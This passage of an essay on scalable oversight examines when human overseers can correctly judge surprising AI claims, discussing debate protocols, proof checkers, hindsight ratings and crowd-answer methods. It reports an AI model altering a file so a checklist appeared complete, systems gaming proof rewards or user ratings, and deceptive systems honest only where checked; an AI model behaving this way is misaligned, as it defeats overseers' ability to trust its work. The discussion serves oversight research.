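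*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a plan in which these problems could matter a great deal. AI agents would research whether the next AI system is safe, and people or agents would combine the results into one overall assessment. Most procedures for splitting up such work assume that a person can judge every part correctly. But some parts, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, would still need judgement, and experts would disagree about them. Splitting the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in this kind of research.

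They also warn against treating results that share an assumption as independent. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, that chance is 10%. Reviewers who share a bias create the same problem.

### Small steps as a remedy

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes was about 40 when he came across Pythagoras's theorem in an open copy of Euclid. According to John Aubrey's *Brief Lives*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he swore and said "this is impossible". He then read the proof, which referred him to an earlier proposition, which referred him to another, and so on until he was convinced. Aubrey wrote this down about fifty years later, so the details may be embellished, but the story illustrates the remedy well because Hobbes accepted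 the theorem in small steps after rejecting it as a whole.

At the rates from Experiment 3, overseers accept a surprising leap 53% of the time. If a system can replace the leap with five believable steps, they accept all five 62% of the time. The advantage disappears at seven steps, because each step adds another chance of a careless rejection. Majority voting prevents most of these rejections, though it does little for a surprising leap. If nine overseers vote on each step and the majority decides, all five steps pass more than 99% of the time.

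The same method also makes falsehoods easier to accept. Participants in Experiment 3 accepted only 6% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. If a system split such an argument into five believable steps, one of them invalid, a single judge would accept all five 46% of the time, and majorities of nine judges would do so about 86% of the time. Small steps therefore help overseers only if they make flaws easier to see as well as truths easier to accept.

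Some checks can guarantee this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* compares two ways for a person to check a claimed product of two matrices (large tables of numbers). The person can redo the whole multiplication or spend the same total effort on five short random tests. Each test, if done correctly, catches a wrong product at least half the time.

| Method | False acceptances (at most) | True acceptances (at least) |
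| --- | --- | --- |
| Redo the multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five short tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The short tests meet the targets of at most 5% false acceptances and at least 90% true acceptances, but the full multiplication doesn't. This comparison depends on assumed figures for how mentally demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

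### Accepting every step and rejecting the result

Small steps won't help if the judge agrees with each one and still refuses the conclusion. That can look like plain stubbornness, but it is sometimes right. Here is a well-known false proof that 2 = 1:

1. Let *a* = *b*, where neither is zero.
2. Then *a*² = *ab*.
3. Subtracting *b*² gives (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*).
4. Dividing by *a* − *b* gives *a* + *b* = *b*.
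5. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1.

Step 4 divides by zero. A student who doesn't notice this should still conclude that one of the steps is wrong, because the evidence that 2 is not 1 is far stronger than the evidence that they checked five lines of algebra correctly.

As with the cigarettes syllogism, a judge who rejects the conclusion must lose some confidence in the steps, even if they can't tell which one is wrong. Whether rejecting it is reasonable depends on how often flawed arguments pass the same checks. Suppose a judge gives a conclusion a 1% chance of being true before seeing the argument. If a sound argument passes the checks with probability *t* and a flawed one with probability *f*, passing multiplies the odds of the conclusion by *t*/*f*. With the single-judge rates above, *t* is 0.62 and *f* is 0.46, so the chance rises only to 1.3%, and the judge is right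 to suspect a hidden flaw. If the checks passed 95% of sound arguments and 0.5% of flawed ones, the chance would rise to 66%, and the judge should accept the conclusion.

A judge can therefore soundly infer that an argument is flawed from its seemingly absurd conclusion when the checks miss many flaws and the judge has good independent grounds for disbelieving the conclusion. Neither condition held for vos Savant's critics. Her table of outcomes was short enough to check completely, and their only reason for thinking her answer so unlikely was the intuition in dispute.

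### Naming the faulty step

Developers can tell a reasoned objection from mere disbelief by asking judges which step is wrong before they reject an argument. This gives the developer a specific claim to check, and the training signal can then record what the judge objected to. But it works only if people who rightly reject an argument can usually find its real error.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most oversight experiments don't test this, since they record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. To make such tests possible, they collected long solutions to difficult problems and had experts mark the errors. For the medical set, they chose questions that an AI system mostly got wrong, and clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each. The results below come from an updated version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026).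 The verdict column gives the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when an evaluator accepts most of the correct material and little of the flawed material. The other columns give the share of flawed items in which the evaluator named the error the experts had marked.

| Material | Human verdicts (F1) | Humans named the error | Best AI system named the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical answers | 0.55 | 34% | 80% |
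| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.89 | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for bad reasons | not scored | 26% | 40% |
| Single sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 85% | 82% |
| Single sentences about law | 0.91 | 59% | 82% |
| Single sentences about Lojban grammar | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

On the programming arguments, people gave good verdicts but missed the real problem in 40% of the flawed ones. They did worst on flawed arguments with a correct conclusion, finding the error in only about a quarter. People did well on two of the three sets of single sentences, which suggests that small steps make errors easier to name. But the sets differ in subject and difficulty, and one clinician judged the medical answers while a majority vote of three decided on the surgical sentences.

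These figures may understate people's ability, because an AI system decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and experts often disagree about what is wrong with an argument. Still, if people had been allowed to reject a medical answer only after naming its real error, about two thirds of the flawed answers would have got through.

The rule might not prevent many false rejections either. A judge who disbelieves a correct answer can usually find something to object to, as the students did when they used facts about smoking to reject the cigarettes syllogism. Recchia and colleagues scored people on naming errors only when the material was flawed, so we can't tell from their results how often people invent a fault in a sound argument. A developer would do better to ask judges for the faulty step but let them reject an answer without naming one, and to record "I reject this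 but can't find the error" as a separate verdict.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "obfuscated arguments problem" for cases where a false argument is too complicated for the opponent to find the error, even though both debaters know there is one. The problem arose in earlier experiments with human debaters as well as in theory. If the opponent had to name the faulty step to win, the false argument would succeed.

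Their remedy is a new kind of debate, in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each step is:

1. A prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two continue in the same way on that subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can give the subclaims low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without doing much more computation. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of their first version.

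This protection also works against some correct arguments. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Suppose a proof needs all twenty of its steps to be right, and each step's chance of being right is independent of the others. If each step has a probability of 99%, the proof has a probability of 82%. If the estimator lowers each step to 95%, the proof falls to 36%. A sound argument of this kind can't be distinguished from a false one in the debate, so both lose.

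But the prover needs only one stable argument, and training rewards it for finding one. For the Monty Hall problem, it could use the 400 games that vos Savant asked schoolchildren to play. Switching should win about 267 of them, and a few misrecorded results would hardly change the total.

### Irving's allowance for systematic errors

Even a debate between perfect debaters eventually relies on human judgment. UK AISI's outline of how a developer might show that a system trained by debate is safe therefore assumes good human input, meaning that people reliably reward correct answers to the questions that reach them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to weaken this assumption.

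Irving imagines an evaluation that splits a problem into every relevant part and asks a person about each of the smallest ones. It would be far too large to run in full, so a debate follows only a few of its branches. He models the person as an oracle, a function *H* that takes a question and returns an answer, possibly a different one each time. He assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*, and that nobody knows which ones.

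Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues against her. Bob receives an extra power:

- He chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions.
- Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the person, Bob may replace the answer with any other.
- The rule may mark at most a fraction *ε* of the questions in *μ*.

If Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that survives every such set of changes. Since the person's real errors are one possible set, an argument that survives every set doesn't depend on those errors.

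This can make a truth hard to establish when it rests on few human judgements. Suppose *μ* covers 10,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 0.5%, so Bob can overwrite 50 answers. He can defeat a five-step argument by overwriting the answer to one step. If Alice has several separate arguments, he needs to overwrite one step in each, so she needs more than 50 arguments with no step in common. The result of the 400 games would survive 50 changes, because if Bob reversed the records of 50 wins, switching would still have won about 217 games, more than half.

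The allowance also works only in Bob's favour. If people wrongly reject a true step because they disbelieve it, Alice can't overwrite their answer. Irving's proposal therefore guards against false acceptance but makes false rejection more likely. A developer could limit the damage by treating Alice's defeat as "not established" and holding a second debate in which she argues for the opposite statement. If she lost both, the developer would know the question was still open.

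Irving also discusses which distribution *μ* should be. People might correctly answer nearly all the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer them towards strange ones, most of which they get wrong. A developer can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but still has to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

A rule covering every possible question would also be too large for Bob to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking him whether he would mark each question. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps his answers consistent, and testing him on questions drawn from *μ* shows whether he marks too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

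In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving replied with two options. If a developer knows *μ*, which is itself hard to know, they could sometimes estimate the error rate by comparing people's answers with more accurate ones from larger teams with more expertise and time. This works for careless errors but can fail badly for shared ones. If someone had taken the majority view in the university letters to vos Savant as the truth, they would have judged 92% of the public's letters to be right when those letters were wrong. The other option is to raise *ε* until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this isn't a great solution. It finds the largest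 error allowance that still lets the system make useful progress, which may be smaller than people's real error rate.

Wei Dai also offered an analogy in which the person is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite every one of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant this was, and asked whether Bob chooses his rule after seeing the question. Irving's reply didn't address this, but in the version with Cliff the question comes first, so Bob can use his whole allowance on it.

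## Can checking be arranged so that the overseer's intuition matters less?

Checking can depend less on the overseer's intuition when someone can state the question formally or settle it by trying the answer out. For some other questions, a developer can adjust overseers' verdicts statistically, but this requires good information about what the overseers believe.

### What a proof checker guarantees

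A proof checker is a program that tests whether a mathematical proof follows from its axioms. Lean is the one mathematicians have adopted most widely. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean's formal language. A part of the program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, regardless of whether anyone believes the conclusion. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that the kernel is small and that people can export a proof and check it independently. The false proof that 2 = 1 would fail at the division, because the rule for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor is not zero.

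noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two ways to leave gaps in a Lean proof. Writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes Lean provisionally accept that step and everything built on it. Another command has a compiler do part of the checking, which means trusting a much larger program. Anyone can search a file for these, and the main files for the ten results contained neither.

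People must still judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim, because no search can settle that. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. A reader who finds this theorem absurd is right to suspect the translation. A mistranslated theorem that looks plausible is more dangerous, because readers have no reason to check it against the original claim.

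AI systems now often do the translation as well. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool that takes a problem in ordinary English, states it in Lean and proves it. A separate checker then verifies every step. If a developer rewarded such a system only for proofs that pass, the system could learn to state an easier theorem than the one it was given. The overseer therefore still has to check the formal statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

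### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Some results had no formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that these might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof can't contain a mistake like this, because a later step would fail to check. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that people found within a day.

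On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges you must walk along to get between its two most distant corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is 3, which is also its diameter. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of sides and dimensions always exceeds the diameter, and OpenAI's model proved that none does.

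The proof is 57 pages long, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. Nobody could confirm it by building an example, since the smallest polytope it constructs has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. That estimate comes from an AI system quoted by Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

### How quickly did specialists accept the results?

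Some specialists accepted the Hirsch result within days. Huiberts, who works on optimization, believed it without having looked at the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Gil Kalai had organised a collective attempt to prove or disprove the conjecture in 2010. Four days after the release, he announced the answer in the title of a blog post, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), and wrote that he was especially happy to see it.

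These are only two people, and neither had to overcome firm disbelief. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, describes conjectures as beliefs that reveal mathematicians' experience, intuition and biases. Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected this conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a better test, because many results about which problems are hard to solve depend on it. It concerns a puzzle with *n* switches and a list of rules, each naming three switches and a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. The hypothesis is that for some constant *c* greater than 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. On 26 October,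 OpenAI announced a refutation that had been checked in Lean, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that Anthropic also produced a refutation.

The experts have taken longer in this case. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the effort to understand and publish its AI's refutation of a hypothesis from 1999. Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team rewrote it before release. They plan to produce a proof that people can read in full, review it online by the end of the year and meet in person in 2027.

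Lean had therefore checked the proof long before specialists could follow it, much as Erdős accepted a simulation before he understood the answer. The specialists' reading is still useful because, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, people have to check the formal statement even when a machine has checked the proof.

People also have to work out what a theorem implies. They usually describe the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems, as walking along the edges of a polytope. The Hirsch result rules out a fast worst-case guarantee for any version that works exactly like this. But Huiberts explains that practical versions work differently, and that versions which slightly perturb the problem do have such a guarantee. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the theorem that the simplex method is slow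 in practice, even though the proof is correct.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

Some surprising results can be checked without a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, concerns maps that move each point of a space to a new position given by polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it never sends two points to the same place.

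Mathematicians tried to prove this for 87 years. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample, which 观察者网 printed in *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026). It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*), where

*P* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*Q* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*R* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes some algebra, but a reader can easily check by hand that the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so even someone who had believed the conjecture for decades could give it up in an afternoon.

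### Judging by results

Outside mathematics, the nearest equivalent to a proof checker is to try an answer and see what happens. Simulations persuaded backgammon experts to give up an opening they had played for 30 years, and playing the Monty Hall problem out with cards persuaded many people of the correct answer. Developers can build this into training by asking for ratings of an answer only after its consequences are known.

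Ordinarily, people rate advice before they know how it turned out, so they are partly rating their own prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the advice itself can distort this prediction. Training then rewards a system for making people too optimistic. Their alternative has four steps:

1. A user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision.
2. A separate model simulates what happens next.
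3. The evaluator sees the simulated result and then rates the chatbot.
4. Training uses this rating.

The developers can keep the conversation out of the simulator's instructions, so the chatbot can't get a better simulated result by misleading the user about a product.

Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given in hindsight, with another AI model playing the user. They recruited 200 people to shop with one of the assistants for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They scored each decision −1 if the person bought something unsuitable and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

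| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned the result, so immediate ratings would not have shown which one gave better advice.

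This experiment mainly addresses false acceptance, because the first assistant's fault was to make products sound better than they were. It does less to address false rejection. Only buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, so someone who bought nothing because they disbelieved a true recommendation would never have found out.

The same problem affects any overseer who decides whether to act on an answer. An overseer who rejects a plan usually never sees its result, just as no one sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Where failure would do little harm, a developer can try out a random sample of the rejected plans, which checks them without relying on an auditor's intuition. In the earlier syllogism example, checking about 12% of the answers to counterintuitive questions was enough to make answering correctly worthwhile.

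A simulation can replace a real trial that is too dangerous or slow, but only if the simulator is right about the disputed point. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort an inaccurate simulator. But the chatbot can learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator is built on the overseers' misconception, it will show the conventional plan succeeding and the better plan failing, and evaluators will take this as confirmation.

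### When results reward a shortcut

A good result shows that a plan worked by some measure, but not that it worked in an acceptable way. This matters little in Go, where any legal move is acceptable. Outside games, changing the measurement may be easier for a system than doing the job. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Denison and others in which a language model altered a file so that a checklist appeared complete.

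Training on real results can also reward a dangerous method if it rarely causes harm. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 hours of work each time, but one use in 1,000 destroys data worth 100,000 hours of work. Each use then loses 90 hours on average. But 500 trials have a 61% chance of passing without a disaster, and training would then reward the shortcut every time. An overseer who rejected it on sight would have been right. This risk is one reason some researchers leave outcomes out of the training signal.

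### Correcting for what the overseer believes

Another approach is to accept that overseers will make mistakes and try to interpret their verdicts correctly. In an early experiment that Lang and Forré describe, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded it. A developer who knew what they believed could have counted their approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

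Lang and Forré model this mathematically. They assume that a person gives a weight to each feature they care about in an AI system's behavior. The person's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. The true value uses the same weights but multiplies them by how strongly each feature is actually present. A developer who knows the person's beliefs can work out the weights from the scores, then apply them to the facts.

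Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented scores. An overseer rates three pieces of computer code:

| Code | What the overseer believes about it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Works | 2 |
| B | Works and is simple | 3 |
| C | Works but has a security flaw | −8 |

The overseer's score for code A shows that working code is worth 2 points. Comparing A with B shows that simplicity adds 1 point, and comparing A with C shows that a security flaw subtracts 10. Suppose A also has a security flaw that the overseer missed. Its true value to the overseer is then 2 − 10 = −8, so the developer should train the system to avoid such code even though the overseer gave it a positive score.

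The same calculation could restore the points that a correct but counterintuitive answer loses. If an overseer gives clear answers 5 points when they seem correct and 1 point when they seem wrong, correctness is worth 4 points. A clear, correct answer that the overseer disbelieved would get 1 point from the overseer but count as 5 in training.

The overseer's values remain ambiguous when two sets of weights fit every score but imply different true values for something the system could do. Without code C, the overseer would never have noticed a security flaw, so any weight for flaws, even a positive one, would fit the scores. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the overseer believes they have seen. Overseers can miss some flaws, but they must sometimes notice each kind.

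Applying this to real overseers requires knowing both what they believe and what is true. Lang and Forré suggest taking both from a capable AI model. Its internal activity would represent the facts, and the activity of a second version, told to think like a typical human evaluator, would represent the overseer's beliefs. The second version might instead be an earlier, less capable one. The developer would learn the weights from the second version and apply them to the first. The second version resembles the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues feared training would produce, but the developer would build it deliberately and use it only to interpret feedback.

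The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and it identifies imitating human beliefs as the most precarious part of the method. A model told to think like a person may change what it writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. The method could also do harm if the developer were wrong about what the overseer believes. If code A had no security flaw, but the model representing the facts mistakenly found one, training would penalise good code and treat the overseer's correct verdict as a misunderstanding. A developer who can explain away any objection in this way loses much of the protection that overseers provide.

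### The surprisingly popular answer

When a few overseers know the truth and most don't, a majority vote discards what the few know. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, recover some of that knowledge by asking each person to give an answer and predict how many others will give each answer. Their method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

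One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city. Suppose 65 out of 100 people say yes and, on average, expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35 say no. They know the capital is Harrisburg and realise that most people don't, so they expect only 30% to say no. The average prediction for "no" is 0.65 × 20% + 0.35 × 30% = 23.5%. The actual share is 35%, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it.

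An idealised case shows why this works. Suppose everyone knows how people would vote if Philadelphia were the capital and how they would vote if it weren't, but not everyone knows which is true. More people would vote no if it weren't. Anyone who is unsure will predict a "no" share between the two, so when the true answer is no, the average prediction for "no" is too low.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

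The method depends on some people knowing the truth and expecting to be outnumbered, and on the majority not overestimating how many people disagree with them. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail.

| People who answer correctly | Agreement they expect | Correct answers the others expect | Average prediction | Answer selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 30% | 20% | 23.5% | Correct |
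| 35% | 70% | 20% | 37.5% | Wrong |
| 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Wrong |

In the second row, the minority is right but thinks that most people agree with it. In the third, the minority knows that it is outnumbered, but it is so small that the correct answer loses when the majority modestly overestimates its share. That row has the same split as the public's letters to vos Savant. For the correct answer to win there, the majority would have to expect fewer than about 8% of people to give it.

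The method can also select a false belief when the minority who hold it know they are outnumbered. If 15% of people believe a conspiracy theory and expect 20% to agree, while everyone else expects 5%, the average prediction is about 7%. Actual support is higher than that, so the method selects the conspiracy theory. Prelec and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that people start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which is often untrue for political questions.

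Overseers who have been persuaded by a counterintuitive argument may be unusually good at the prediction, because they can remember disbelieving the conclusion. A developer could also pay overseers in a way that doesn't favour the conventional answer. Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share (a geometric average of the predictions), and adds a reward for accurate predictions. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 0.42 and "yes" about -0.16. This gives an overseer who knows the answer a reason to report it even when most colleagues will disagree.

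None of this has to involve an AI system, and using it to train one would add a risk. The system could learn to write arguments, sound or unsound, that convince a few people but also make them realize that nobody else will be convinced.

### Questions that these methods don't reach

Suppose an AI system advises a government that a popular treaty will make war more likely over the next 40 years. No one can state this prediction as a theorem in Lean, and the outcome will come too late to train the system and will be weak evidence even then. If one forecaster gave war a 30% chance and another gave it 60%, the outbreak of war would only double the odds in favour of the second. A developer could instead score the system on thousands of one-year forecasts, but nobody knows how well skill at those transfers to 40-year forecasts.

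In military strategy, opponents also respond to what they see, so a general can try a surprising plan only once. Simulating the plan first requires assumptions about the enemy, which may be what is in dispute. Asking officers to predict each other's opinions helps only if some of them already know whether the plan would work.

In ethics, people can agree about every consequence of an action and still disagree about whether it is right. Lang and Forré's method takes the overseer's values as its target, so it can correct a false belief about what an action does but not a mistaken view of whether the action is wrong. If a system argued that a common practice was a serious moral wrong, overseers who found this absurd could not test the claim by experiment. They would have to weigh the argument against their own convictions and their reasons for trusting the system.

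## When is an overseer right to reject a surprising conclusion?

An overseer is right to disbelieve a surprising conclusion when their reasons for doubt outweigh the system's record on similar claims. They can also be right not to act on a conclusion they believe if a mistake would do enough harm. Neither doubt nor caution is a reason to train the system to stop giving the answer.

### One argument, two starting points

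Suppose an AI system argues for a surprising claim and the overseer finds no flaw in the argument. As with the false proof that 2 = 1, how far this should change the overseer's mind depends on how often bad arguments pass the same inspection. Say the overseer misses the flaw in 30% of bad arguments and finds no flaw in 95% of good ones. For simplicity, suppose also that the system has good arguments for its true claims and bad ones for its false claims. The overseer is then 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, times as likely to find no flaw if the claim is true as if it is false, so finding none multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 3.2.

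An overseer who gave the claim a 2% chance beforehand should now give it about 6%, so they can reasonably go on disbelieving it.

A second overseer ignores their own impression and starts from the system's record. People have checked many of its surprising claims, and 95% of those were right. If the same reading turns up no errors, this overseer should put the probability that the claim is correct at about 98%.

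Both overseers apply Bayes' theorem correctly and are equally good at finding flaws. They disagree only about the starting probability, or prior, so rereading the argument won't settle their dispute.

The first overseer has overlooked that the system's assertion is itself evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on what the system's track record covers. Suppose the system answers 95% of all yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no. Among claims that really have a 2% chance of being true, it would correctly assert 1.9% (2% × 95%) and wrongly assert 4.9% (98% × 5%), so 28% of the claims it asserts would be true.

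| Starting point | Before reading | After a clean reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The overseer's own belief | 2% | 6% |
| That belief, plus a 95% record on all questions | 28% | 55% |
| A 95% record on surprising claims | 95% | 98% |

The last row requires a system to be right about 95% of claims that really deserve a 2% chance. To do that, it would have to assert such claims about 930 times as often when they are true as when they are false. If a system has this record, either it is extraordinarily accurate or the overseers' 2% estimates were much too low. Overseers should change their minds in both cases.

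### Does the record carry over?

A system's track record can include only claims that somebody managed to check. The physicists who disagreed with GPT-6 Astra, for example, could redo their calculations. Overseers most need help with claims that nobody can check, and a system may be less reliable on those. Its skill may not extend to them, or training may have rewarded it for truth on checkable questions and for approval on the rest. A deceptive system might also be honest only where it expected people to catch it lying.

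Let *c* be the chance that the record carries over to the new claim, and suppose that the overseer's own 2% applies if it doesn't. The starting probability is then 0.95*c* + 0.02(1 − *c*). If *c* is 50%, the claim starts at 48.5% and rises to 75% after a clean reading. Even if *c* is only 24%, a clean reading brings the claim to about 50%. But doubt about whether the record carries over limits how confident the overseer can become. If *c* is 90%, the claim reaches 95% after a clean reading, compared with 98% if *c* were 100%.

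### Arguments selected to convince

Finding no error in an argument is weaker evidence that it is sound if the system chose the argument because it would pass the overseer's inspection. Suppose the system writes *n* arguments for each claim, knows which ones the overseer would accept, and submits one of those if it can. If the overseer has a 70% chance of catching each bad argument, and mistakes on different arguments are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* bad arguments passes is 1 − 0.7^*n*.

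| Drafts to choose from | Bad arguments get through | Claim that started at 2% | Claim that started at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 6.1% | 98.4% |
| 3 | 66% | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 2.1% | 95.1% |

With ten drafts, the overseer learns almost nothing from the reading and should stay close to their original view. Training on overseers' verdicts can have this effect even if no one deliberately selects arguments, because it makes the styles of argument that overseers accept more common.

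Finding a flaw in an argument is evidence against its conclusion. With a single draft, an overseer reports a flaw in 70% of bad arguments and 5% of good ones, so a reported flaw divides the odds that the claim is true by 14. But a claim that was 95% likely to be true beforehand would still have a 58% chance of being true.

### Judging a source by what it says

Overseers often have no checked record, so they judge a system partly by how sensible its claims sound. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model of this kind of judgement, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with a rival. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one answers at random, asserting the claim with probability *a*. Let *h* be the listener's belief in the claim before the report and *r* their trust, meaning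 the probability they give to the source being reliable. After the source asserts the claim, Bayes' theorem gives

new belief = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

new trust = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

With *r* at 90% and *a* at 50%, the source is right 95% of the time. If it asserts a claim the listener thought 2% likely, belief in the claim rises to 28%, as in the earlier table, while trust in the source falls from 90% to 26%. If it instead asserts a claim the listener thought 80% likely, trust rises to 94%.

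People do something similar. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 131 people rated the reliability of speakers from 0 to 10, before and after hearing them make a claim. One speaker was a nurse in some versions and a drug addict in others. Expected claims, such as that drinking a lot helps a severe cough, raised the ratings by 0.45 on average. Unexpected claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies, lowered them by 1.12. When the study was repeated with 79 people, ratings again rose after expected claims, but they fell by only 0.2 after unexpected ones, which was too small to distinguish from no change.

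The speaker also affected belief in the claim. In a companion experiment, a reliable speaker made claims more convincing by 1.84 points out of 10, and an unreliable one made them less convincing by 0.72. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) found that the effects of an argument's content and its source's reliability multiply, as Bayes' theorem predicts, so each matters more when the other is strong.

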